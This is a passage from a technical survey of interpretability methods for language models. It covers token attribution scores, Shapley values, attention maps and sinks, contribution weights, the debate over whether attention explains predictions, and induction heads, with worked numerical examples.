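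Distance had a positive coefficient (1.13), so the top word tended to have a larger ΔLP the further back it was. Oh and Schuler take this as a sign that the model can use distant words and that these words contribute a lot when it does. This may partly be a selection effect, since a distant word enters the data only if its ΔLP is larger than that of every nearer word.

In a second test, Oh and Schuler compared ΔLP directly with syntax, using *Wall Street Journal* text. If a word had $n$ syntactic links to earlier words in its sentence, they took the $n$ earlier words with the highest ΔLP and counted how many were the linked ones. On average 56% were, against 29% for words chosen at random. The match was closest for adjectives and their nouns (83%) and for compounds (80%), whose words also tend most strongly to occur together. But verbs and their direct objects reached 70% despite having low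 PMI, so co-occurrence doesn't explain all of the match between ΔLP and syntax.

For coreference, the earlier word that contributed most to the prediction belonged to a mention of the same thing in 61% of cases for singular names but only 27% for personal pronouns. Always choosing the most recent pronoun worked better for pronouns, at 37%. Names often recur word for word, and earlier occurrences of the word being predicted contributed a lot.

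These results come from one small model and one language. Later work supports the finding about repetition. Hu and colleagues found that much larger models gain most from distant text when it contains the same token sequence. Hong and colleagues applied their decomposition to larger models, but they tested whether the scores identify necessary tokens and did not compare word pairing with syntax.

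### Why one word and not another

A token can raise the probability of a word without favouring it over the main alternative. Hong and colleagues scored the tokens that led Llama to predict "Germany" in a sentence about an artist who lives in Berlin, the capital of some country. "Capital" scored 5.3, higher than "Berlin" at 3.5. But "capital" makes any country's name likely, so it probably does little to explain why the model predicted "Germany" rather than "France".

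Contrastive explanations address this by scoring the difference between the chosen word $w$ and an alternative $f$, known as the foil. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, define the score of token $s$ as

$$\Delta_{(w-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta\text{logit}_{w \leftarrow s} - \Delta\text{logit}_{f \leftarrow s}$$

A dark cell means the token moved the model towards $w$ and away from $f$. A token that raises both logits equally scores 0. Subtraction works with any method that scores single words, including erasure.

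Ferrando and colleagues score each token by first calculating how much each position adds to the logit through the attention heads of each layer. Because a position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, they then split its contribution among those tokens according to their estimated shares of the mixture. In their example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time" after "Once upon a". If "upon" makes up half of the first mixture and a quarter of the second, its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. They analyse the contributions of the MLP blocks separately and do not trace them back to tokens.

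To test the scores, they used sentences in which an earlier word determines the grammatically correct choice, such as "has" or "have", and checked how highly each method ranked that word. They tested six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their method ranked the decisive word higher than gradients or erasure did, and its lead was clearest for subject–verb agreement, where that word can be far from the verb. In one sentence whose subject noun was "report", their method picked out that noun, while erasure and two gradient methods each highlighted different words.

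This test measures how well a method's rankings agree with grammar. If a model relied on some other cue, a faithful method would rank that cue first and do badly on the test. Ferrando and colleagues therefore dropped two sets of sentences in which a word such as "many" already showed that the subject was plural. They also have some evidence that their scores reflect what the model uses, since the model was much more likely to choose the wrong form when the decisive word contributed little.

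*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported a different result for diffusion language models, which refine a whole stretch of text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. It applied a contrastive score to reasoning problems that required the model to follow a chain of facts. The scores were concentrated on the relevant facts as strongly when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so a dark cell on the right evidence does not guarantee that the model has drawn the right conclusion from it.

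### When two tokens carry the same information

Suppose a name occurs twice in the context. The correct next word has a probability of 0.8 if at least one occurrence remains and 0.1 if neither does. Deleting either occurrence alone leaves the probability at 0.8, so erasure gives each a score of 0, even though deleting both lowers the probability by 0.7.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the tokens. Write $v(S)$ for the probability of the word when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of a token is its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the $N$ tokens:

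$$\phi_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni s} \frac{v(S \cup \{s\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

Two occurrences can be added in two orders. In either order, the first occurrence raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, and the second leaves it unchanged. Each occurrence comes first in one of the two orders, so its value is the average, (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.7.

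| What the researcher does | Earlier occurrence | Later occurrence | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one occurrence | 0 | 0 | Does the prediction need this occurrence, given everything else? |
| Keep one and remove the other | 0.7 | 0.7 | Is this occurrence enough without the other? |
| Remove both | 0.7 for the pair | 0.7 for the pair | Does the prediction depend on the name at all? |
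| Lengthen the context backwards | 0 | 0.7 | Does this occurrence add anything to the text after it? |
| Compute Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.35 | What is a fair share of the total effect? |

No removal changes the probability by 0.35, so a Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any single edit. It also doesn't distinguish redundant tokens from tokens that work only together. If the probability were 0.8 with both occurrences and 0.1 otherwise, each Shapley value would again be 0.35, but erasing either occurrence would lower the probability by 0.7. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to measure the effect of removing each occurrence alone and of removing both.

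A decomposition with fixed attention weights can overstate the effect of removing one occurrence of a repeated name. Suppose a head gives each of two occurrences a weight of 0.45 and the rest of the text 0.10. If one occurrence is removed, the softmax raises the weight of the other to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the head copies almost as much of the name as before. The decomposition keeps the second weight at 0.45, so subtracting one occurrence appears to remove half of what the head copied.

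Redundancy matters especially for distant tokens, because an important name usually occurs many times in a text. Erasure can then make every occurrence appear to have little effect, while context length probing tends to attribute the most effect to the nearest one.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula covers every subset of the tokens, and 20 tokens already have more than a million subsets. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the model with a simpler predictor. For each context token, it stores a vector that represents the text before that token. To explain a token in the model's answer, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the one for the text before the answer token, then predicts the next token by a vote among the context tokens that go with them. Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for this predictor, but they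 explain its prediction rather than the model's. A context token can score above 0 only if it is identical to the answer token, so "keys" could never score above 0 for "are". The method is better suited to finding where a copied number or name came from. On two benchmarks of this task, Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11–23% higher than earlier methods.

### The objection that deletion creates unnatural text

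Deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet" leaves "The to the cabinet", which is ungrammatical. If a model then gives "are" a low probability, the cause may be the broken sentence rather than the loss of a plural noun. O'Connor and Andreas retrained their models on altered text for a similar reason, but retraining a model for every token in a figure is impractical.

Cífka and Liutkus avoid the problem by removing text only from the start. Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut them into chunks of fixed length, so the chunks often begin mid-sentence. A shortened context is therefore normal input, at least for models trained this way. However, the method can't remove a token from the middle while keeping the text before it.

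Another solution is to replace the token with a plausible one. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every possible replacement $s'$:

$$A_s = \log \frac{q(r \mid x)}{\sum_{s'} B(s')\, q(r \mid x_{s \to s'})}$$

Here $r$ is the model's response and $B(s')$ is the model's own probability that $s'$ stands in that position, given the text on both sides, so tokens that would break the sentence get little weight. A left-to-right model doesn't output $B$ directly, but we can compute it with Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of $s'$ after the earlier text by the probability of the later text after $s'$, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1.

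Suppose that singular and plural nouns are equally likely in "The … to the cabinet", and that "are" has a probability of 0.1 when the noun is singular and 0.6 when it is plural. The average is 0.35, so the score of "keys" is ln(0.6/0.35), or 0.54. Replacing "keys" with "key" gave 1.79. The figures differ because the first compares "keys" with not knowing the noun, while the second compares it with a singular noun.

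Shilpika and colleagues tried this on eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and seven prompts. In one prompt, which began with the label "Passage", a Llama model gave a muddled answer, and the second half of the label had a negative score. The model's top replacement suggested the word "Sentence", and changing the label to that made the answer coherent. This is only one case, but it shows that a negative score can point to wording worth changing. The method doesn't solve the redundancy problem, because a name that is easy to guess from the rest of the text has few likely replacements and scores close to 0. It also takes a lot of computation, since the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

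Decomposition does not require altering the text. But if we subtract one token's contribution and keep the attention weights that token helped to set, the result may not match the model's behaviour on any input.

### Influence through several generated tokens

When a model writes out its reasoning before an answer, its earlier sentences become part of the context for what it writes next. A fact in the prompt may shape the second sentence of the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. If a researcher measures only the prompt's direct influence on the answer, that fact can look irrelevant.

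Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score the influence of every sentence on every later generated sentence, using any of the existing methods. They set negative scores to 0 and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix $A$, they add up the influence along all paths:

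$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Suppose 0.8 of the influence on an answer comes from a generated sentence and 0.2 comes from the second sentence of the prompt. Of the influence on the generated sentence, 0.9 comes from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The first prompt sentence then has a total influence of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on the answer, and the second has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Their direct influence alone is 0 and 0.2.

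Walker and Ewetz tested this with four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received a roughly equal share of the influence, between half and one and a half times the average. Following the paths raised this proportion in 17 of 20 comparisons. With Llama 3 8B and erasure, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44. However, an equal share is a questionable standard, since a model might depend on one fact more than another.

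In the other test, which needed no such standard, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracked the probability of the original output. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall early. It fell earlier with the path method in all 80 comparisons reported across three datasets and two versions of the test. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets and 16% on the third. But a prompt full of end-of-text tokens is unnatural, so the test may favour scores that come from the same kind of replacement.

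Multiplying shares also assumes that each step passes on influence in proportion to the shares it received. A generated sentence might take its subject from one fact and a number from another, while the answer depends only on the number. Multiplying would still give the first fact a share of the influence on the answer. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified account of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that reason about images.

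In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measure how much each reasoning step influences every later step. They delete one step, run the model once on the remaining text, and record how the average log-probability of each later step changes. The later steps keep their original wording, so the scores don't show what the model would have written without the deleted step.

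To test faithfulness, they deleted the highest-scoring steps, up to 20% of those before a given step, and measured how far its log-probability fell. They tested four models on five datasets. On school mathematics problems with a Llama-based model, the total fall was 231 for their method (higher is better), 196 for the closest earlier method, which compares whole distributions, and at best 107 when the model was asked to rank the steps. Their method also led in nearly every other comparison. However, no other ranking can beat it when only one step is deleted, and the test favours it in general because both the method and the test delete steps and measure log-probability.

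Wei and colleagues also tried adding random pairs of deletions, which could in principle reveal redundant steps. The improvement was small, 232 instead of 231 in the same example. This doesn't show that redundancy is rare, because fifty steps form 1,225 pairs, and fifty random pairs would include a particular redundant pair only about 4% of the time.

In the resulting scores, the original question's sentences strongly influenced the first reasoning steps, then had less influence, and then had more again between about 50% and 80% of the way through the reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question at that stage to check an answer, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

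## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

Measuring a token's influence takes extra runs of the model or a way of splitting up its computation, whereas the model computes attention weights in every run. An attention map plots these weights for one head on one text. Whether the model used a token also depends on what the head copied from it and what later layers did with that information. The map doesn't show either of these, so a dark cell doesn't prove that the model used the token.

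### How to read a map

Each row of a map belongs to a reading position, and each column to a position that the head can read. Suppose a head scores "keys" 2 and every other token 0, wherever it reads from. Its map is then:

| Reading position | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | | | | |
| keys | 0.12 | 0.88 | | | |
| to | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | | |
| the | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
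| cabinet | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The upper right is empty because a head cannot attend to later positions, and each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding. The weight on "keys" falls from 0.88 to 0.65 only because more tokens share the total. Comparing each weight with an even share of its row, which is 0.5 in the second row and 0.2 in the fifth, helps account for this. The 1 in the top left corner is uninformative because the first token can attend only to itself.

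In larger maps, the weights form shapes. A vertical stripe means many positions read the same token, as with "keys" here. A line along the diagonal means each position reads its own token, and a line one cell below the diagonal comes from a previous-token head. If a passage occurs twice, a head that looks for earlier occurrences produces a short line parallel to the diagonal and below it by about the distance between the passages.

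### Where the heads of GPT-2 attend

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) computed statistics on the attention maps of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. They excluded this attention from their analysis because they considered it uninformative.

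Vig and Belinkov then measured how much of each head's remaining attention connected words with a direct syntactic link, such as a verb and its subject. This share was highest in the middle layers, but the individual head with the highest share, 42%, was a previous-token head. In these sentences, a word has a 42% chance of a syntactic link with its neighbour, so a head that always attends to the previous token reaches 42% without responding to grammar. Vig and Belinkov could recognise this head because its attention weights hardly changed from one sentence to the next.

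For distance, they averaged the number of tokens between the two positions, weighted by attention:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum A_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum A_{ij}}$$

The deepest layers attended over the greatest average distance. The first two layers also attended further back than the three after them, probably because many of their heads spread their attention widely. The head with the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, instead concentrated on single words in repeated phrases, as an induction head would. Heads that attended further back tended to put a smaller share of their attention on syntactic links (correlation −0.73), which fits the short average span of those links, 3.89 tokens.

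The sentences averaged only 27.7 tokens, so the study doesn't cover the distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens over which earlier text still helps prediction. In deep layers, the distance between two positions also doesn't reliably show how far information has travelled, because the streams there already contain what heads in earlier layers copied from other positions.

### From a high weight to a claim about use

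These statistics describe where heads attend. To conclude that the model used token $j$, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. The head gives token $j$ a high weight.
2. It therefore moves information from position $j$.
3. That information is about token $j$.
4. It changes the prediction.

The weight is a simple measurement for a single head and text, but averages can mislead. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged weights over all heads and layers at distances from 5 to 100 tokens. The averages fell steeply up to about 50 tokens and then levelled off. But at 100 tokens, the average for a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters was 3.7 times as high as at 5 tokens. This happened because their sampling method paired that distance with the first token of the text, which is an attention sink,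 and they dropped that distance from the analysis.

Sinks are also the main reason to doubt that a high weight means much information moves.

### Why a softmax head needs a sink

A softmax head with nothing to copy still has to put its attention weight somewhere, and a sink is a token where that weight has no effect. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that sinks are necessary for at least one kind of task.

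In this task, each sequence begins with a start token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens since the start token, including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo modelled the task on heads in real models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

For a single layer with one head, the proof works by contradiction:

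1. Suppose that, at some position other than the trigger, the head often gives substantial weight to an ordinary token. The output there must be almost zero, so the token's value vector must be almost zero too. (Ran-Milo rules out that several large value vectors cancel.)
2. The head computes this value vector from the token alone, so it is the same when the trigger position reads it.
3. At the trigger, the output must be an average that includes the token. But if its value vector is almost zero, changing the token's content hardly changes the output, although it should change the average.

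The weight must therefore go to the start token, which has no varying content and does not count towards the average. As the model's error approaches zero, the start token's weight approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

The theorem covers models made only of attention layers and measures error by the worst case. It requires the content of the ordinary tokens to vary independently and continuously. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer has a sink in at least one position. The weights on actual tokens must also add up to at least some fixed positive amount. ReLU attention does not meet this condition, because it turns negative scores into zeros and does not rescale the weights to add up to 1. Ran-Milo showed that one ReLU attention layer can solve the task exactly without a sink. The gpt-oss softmax does not meet the condition either, because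 its extra term lets the weights add up to almost 0.

In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models developed sinks, but ReLU models did not. One head in a four-layer softmax model had no sink even though the model solved the task. These results don't prove that every sink in a large language model exists for the same reason.

### The circuit behind the sink in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how one model directs its weight to the first position. In GPT-2, the query includes a learned constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, which is the same at every reading position:

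$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$$

With a query bias $b_Q$, the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ contains the term $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, which depends on the key position $j$ but not on the query position $i$. If this term is large for one key position, it raises every query's score for that position by the same amount, and the map shows a vertical stripe. In most of GPT-2's layers, the term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

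It becomes so large in three steps. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first layer's MLP block turns the vector for position 1 into one with three very large entries. In later layers, the key matrices turn those entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account by changing one part of the model at a time. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each and measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half to the first position, in layers 4 to 11.

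| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| After the first MLP block, swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| At the same point, swap the raw position vectors instead | 0.557 |
| Remove the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
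| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the enormous entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The sink depends decisively on the processed signal for position 1 and hardly at all on which word comes first. Nearly half of the sink survives without the query bias, so some other part of the model must also contribute. The circuit is not universal, because sinks also appear in models without a query bias, in models without MLP blocks and in models without position encoding, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out.

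### Contribution weights

A map shows a stripe at the sink even if the head copies almost nothing from it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how much of a head's output comes from each position. Write $u_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ for the vector that the head would add if it gave position $j$ its full weight. The output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, u_j$$

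Take the dot product of both sides with $o_i$ and divide by $\|o_i\|^2$. The left side becomes 1, and the right side becomes a sum with one term for each position:

$$1 = \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\; o_i \cdot u_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|u_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, u_j)$$

The contribution weight $c_{ij}$ is thus the attention weight times the relative length of the value vector times its alignment with the output.

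Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of (0, 0.05), and an ordinary token has a weight of 0.1 and a value of (1, 0). The sink adds (0, 0.045) and the token adds (0.1, 0), so the output is (0.1, 0.045), with a squared length of 0.012025. The sink contributes 0.045² / 0.012025, or about 17%, of that squared length, and the token contributes 0.1² / 0.012025, or about 83%. Elhage and colleagues prefer to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, which gives shares of 31% and 69%.

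Contribution weights can also be negative. If the sink's value were (−0.05, 0), the output would be (0.055, 0). The token would contribute 182% and the sink −82%, because the sink cancels part of what the token adds.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much each token contributes to the combined output of all heads in a layer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives an average attention weight of 0.708 but has a contribution weight of only 0.142. Attention weight explains 8% of the variance in contribution for the first token and 45% for all other tokens. Multiplying the weight by the alignment raises the latter figure to 83%. For tokens other than the first, a high weight is therefore a rough guide to how much a head moves from them.

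A large contribution may still be irrelevant to the prediction. A head could add a long vector that encodes a word's first letter and a short, perpendicular vector that marks a plural. The plural vector would have a small contribution weight even if the choice between "is" and "are" depended on it.

### Removing the tokens that a measure ranks highest

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared measures of token importance by removing tokens inside four models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they averaged each token's score over the later positions that attend to it. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much perplexity rose. In a second test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little harm.

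On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, for all four models and at every removal rate. Attention weights alone did worst. Including the length of the value vectors helped, and including their direction helped most. The ranking was broadly the same on web text. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on question-answering and other language tasks, contribution weights also allowed the most tokens to be removed before accuracy fell.

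This test suits measures that account for value vectors, because it removes value vectors. The main results also exclude sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did damage more gradually. By the test's standard, that removing important tokens should do the most damage, attention weights are the better measure in this comparison. Cunningham and Muça Cirone regard the collapse as a flaw of attention weights, which rank a structural part of the model above the words that carry meaning. That is fair if the question is which words supply the content the model uses, but the collapse also means that contribution weights can give a low rank to a position the model needs in order to work.

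### Are sinks passive?

A sink is usually described as passive because its value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens point slightly in a common direction (an average cosine of about 0.2), and those of the first token point slightly away from them (about −0.2). Many small weights on irrelevant tokens would add up along the common direction, and the sink cancels part of the sum. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily, so these vectors must have contributed something.

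They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink's weight is somewhat below 1. They attribute this to the opposing directions, but it also happens without opposition. If the sink's value has length 0.2 and is at right angles to an ordinary mix of length 1, the squared length of the output at sink weight $\alpha$ is $0.04\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha = 0.96$. If the cosine between them is −0.2 instead, the minimum moves to $\alpha = 0.93$ and the shortest length falls only from 0.196 to 0.185. The measured directions and the rise in perplexity are therefore better evidence for suppression than the position of this minimum.

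In image models, the same vertical stripe can come from two different computations, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026). Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, and replacing these with zero hardly changed the model's final representations. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, so the head was broadcasting. Removing their contribution did change the representations. Fesser and colleagues also derived a bound on how long a sink's value vector can be if the head is to stay silent. If the sink has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

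$$\|u_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If the sink gets a weight of 0.9, the output is at most 0.05 long, and $V = 1$, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.17 long.

The first token in a language model cannot broadcast in the same way. Each position in an image model can read all the others, but the first position in a language model can read only itself, so it never holds information about the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same start token, a sink there can add only a fixed vector. The model may rely on that vector to cancel noise, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose, or for something else. Shrinking the vector in 29 layers at once shows that the sink in this model isn't entirely passive, but it doesn't show what the model uses the vector for.

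### Whose information a position holds

Even if a head copies a lot from position $j$, the information may concern a different token, which an earlier head read.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found signs of this problem in text classifiers with a single attention layer. Some classifiers had a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions, so the vector at each position could depend on every word, while others processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, a measure of influence, and compared the two rankings. For film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with the word-by-word encoder. For newsgroup posts, the correlations were about 0.1 and 0.65. They suspect that the correlation is weaker with the recurrent encoder because it mixes information from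 different words into each vector. The attention weights apply to these mixed vectors, but an attention map displays them as if they applied to words.

### The dispute over whether attention is explanation

Jain and Wallace also tested whether the weights affect the prediction. They kept the rest of a trained classifier fixed and either shuffled its attention weights or searched for weights that were as different as possible but gave almost the same output. In one negative film review, the model put much of its weight on "waste". Moving that weight to words such as "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. They concluded that a map highlighting "waste" cannot explain the prediction, because the model makes the same prediction when the map highlights "was". One exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words determine the diagnosis and changing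 the weights for a diabetic patient changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. A film review has 179 words on average, and the classifier combines them into a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

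One test compared classifiers that learned their attention weights with classifiers trained with equal weights on all words, using F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. On news topics, equal weights barely lowered the score, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the task doesn't need attention and shuffling the weights proves little. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Second, they gave the recurrent model's trained weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

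Third, they trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This worked, and on film reviews one such model scored 0.906 with clearly different weights. But when the simpler model used weights from a model trained this way, its score dropped to 0.700.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that, because such models exist, attention weights cannot be the only faithful account of how a model reached its prediction. They also found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. They make the weaker claim that the weights can still provide a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a human reader. So neither side holds that a map alone shows what caused a prediction. The recurrent encoder may also have made shuffling the weights look more harmless than it would be in other models, since each position can hold much the same information as its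 neighbours.

Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in several transformers, which raised the average weight on these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smallest LLaMA model, seemed to get worse in a larger LLaMA model, and got better in some cases and worse in others in OPT-1.3B. This is weak evidence against the premise that what a head copies changes the prediction. The increase was small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT, and they confirmed it only at a distance of 5 tokens. They also changed every head, including those for which such words aren't useful, so the experiment doesn't test whether a head's normal weights matter.

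Switching off a whole head tests its effect on a prediction more directly than reading its attention map does. But *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which most heads could be removed with little loss in performance because other heads did similar work. A head can therefore contribute to a prediction even if removing it changes nothing.

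### Tokens that act without direct weight

A token with a low attention weight can still affect the prediction through another position, as "keys" did through "to" in the first section, so a low weight doesn't show that the model ignored the token. The number of such routes grows quickly with depth. In a model with 12 layers, information from three positions back can arrive by 364 routes, which differ in how far it moves in each layer. Only 12 of these cover the distance in a single jump, and each cell in an attention map represents one jump.

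Dangal and Shakya found that inserting commas at approximate clause boundaries reduced the decline in prediction quality at distances of 40 to 80 tokens, although extra attention to such tokens had brought no clear benefit. They suggest that punctuation and other function words matter because of the information that accumulates in their streams. Their comparison texts had random words inserted at random positions, so the placement of the commas may explain part of the difference. If Dangal and Shakya are right, memory-saving methods that discard tokens with little accumulated attention may delete information that the model needs.

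Researchers can follow indirect routes by drawing a graph of the whole computation. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive program that does this. Each node in its graph is the residual stream at one position and depth, and the edges are attention heads and MLP blocks. The user picks a prediction, and the program works backwards from it. At each node, it keeps only the edges that contributed more than a chosen threshold to the vector there, then follows those edges back to earlier nodes. In the example, the graph would lead from "cabinet" back to "to" and from there to "keys".

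For any head in the graph, the program displays the attention map next to a contribution map. The entries in the contribution map add up to the head's importance at that step rather than to 1, so the map can look almost blank for a head that mostly attends to a sink. The program can also list the tokens that a component makes more or less likely. In one example about a war that began in 1732, an MLP block in a small OPT model raised the probability of numbers above 32 for the year the war ended.

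Tufanov and colleagues say that this method is about 100 times faster than patching, which reruns the model many times, replacing one internal part each time. It is faster because it calculates importance from a single run, without any intervention. Many weak edges can fall below the threshold even if they matter together, and an edge can pass it because it carries something irrelevant to the choice between "is" and "are". Cunningham and Muça Cirone add that the kind of distance measure behind these importances cannot distinguish a value vector that supports a head's output from one that opposes it. The edges also represent only what heads and MLP blocks add to the stream, so the graph misses tokens that act only by changing where a later head attends.

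## How heads turn an earlier token into a prediction

An attention map shows which positions a head reads. What the head then adds to the residual stream determines which next token becomes more probable. Researchers have described three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Effect of the head's output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Raises the logit of the token that the head attends to | A head attends to "Hart" and raises "Hart" |
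| Mapping | Raises the logit of a different token with a fixed relation to the attended one | A head attends to "Monday" and raises "Tuesday" |
| Triggering | Activates an MLP neuron, which raises the logit of one particular token | A head responds to "as early" and activates a neuron that raises "as" |

A neuron here is one entry of the longer vector inside an MLP block. In copying and mapping, the head's own OV circuit determines which token is promoted, whereas in triggering the neuron determines it.

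### Copying with two layers of heads

After "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", a likely next token is "Hart". "Hart" rarely follows "Alex" in general, so the model has to take it from the context.

A single attention layer can't reliably use an earlier "Alex Hart" to predict "Hart" after a second "Alex", because each key depends only on the token at its own position (and, in some models, on the position itself). A head at the second "Alex" could attend to the first "Alex", since the tokens match, but the residual stream at that position contains no information about "Hart", which comes later. The head could also attend directly to "Hart", but it would give "Hart" the same score if the text said "Sarah Hart", because the key at "Hart" contains no information about the token before it.

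Heads in one-layer models still copy a great deal. By a measure that Elhage and colleagues devised, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mainly copied. They copied a token only to places where it was a plausible continuation according to the training text. Some of them could even complete a split word. At "R", the first half of a split "Ralph", such a head attends to an earlier unsplit "Ralph" and raises "alph". This works because the link between "R" and "Ralph" is stored in the model's parameters. For a pair of names that the model first meets in the context, it needs two layers:

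1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Hart" attends to "Alex" and adds a mark to the stream at "Hart" that means "after Alex".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Alex" has a query that matches this mark, so it attends to "Hart".
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token "Hart" from the same stream and raises its logit.

The text has eleven tokens. If "Hart" scores 6 and the other ten score 0, the weight on "Hart" is $e^6/(e^6+10)$, or 0.98. Suppose the OV circuit then adds 3 to the logit of "Hart", which had a probability of 5%. Its odds rise from 0.053 to 0.053 × $e^3$ = 1.06, which is a probability of about 51%. If the probability had started at 0.1%, the same addition would raise it only to 2%. So even a head that puts nearly all its weight on the right token may not change the model's top prediction.

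### Key composition

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads key composition, because the first head's output changes a key that the second head reads. Write $e_A$ and $e_H$ for the embeddings of "Alex" and "Hart", and $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the previous token, and we ignore the rest of the first layer, the stream at "Hart" becomes $e_H + W_{OV}^{(1)} e_A$. The induction head's score for "Hart" is then

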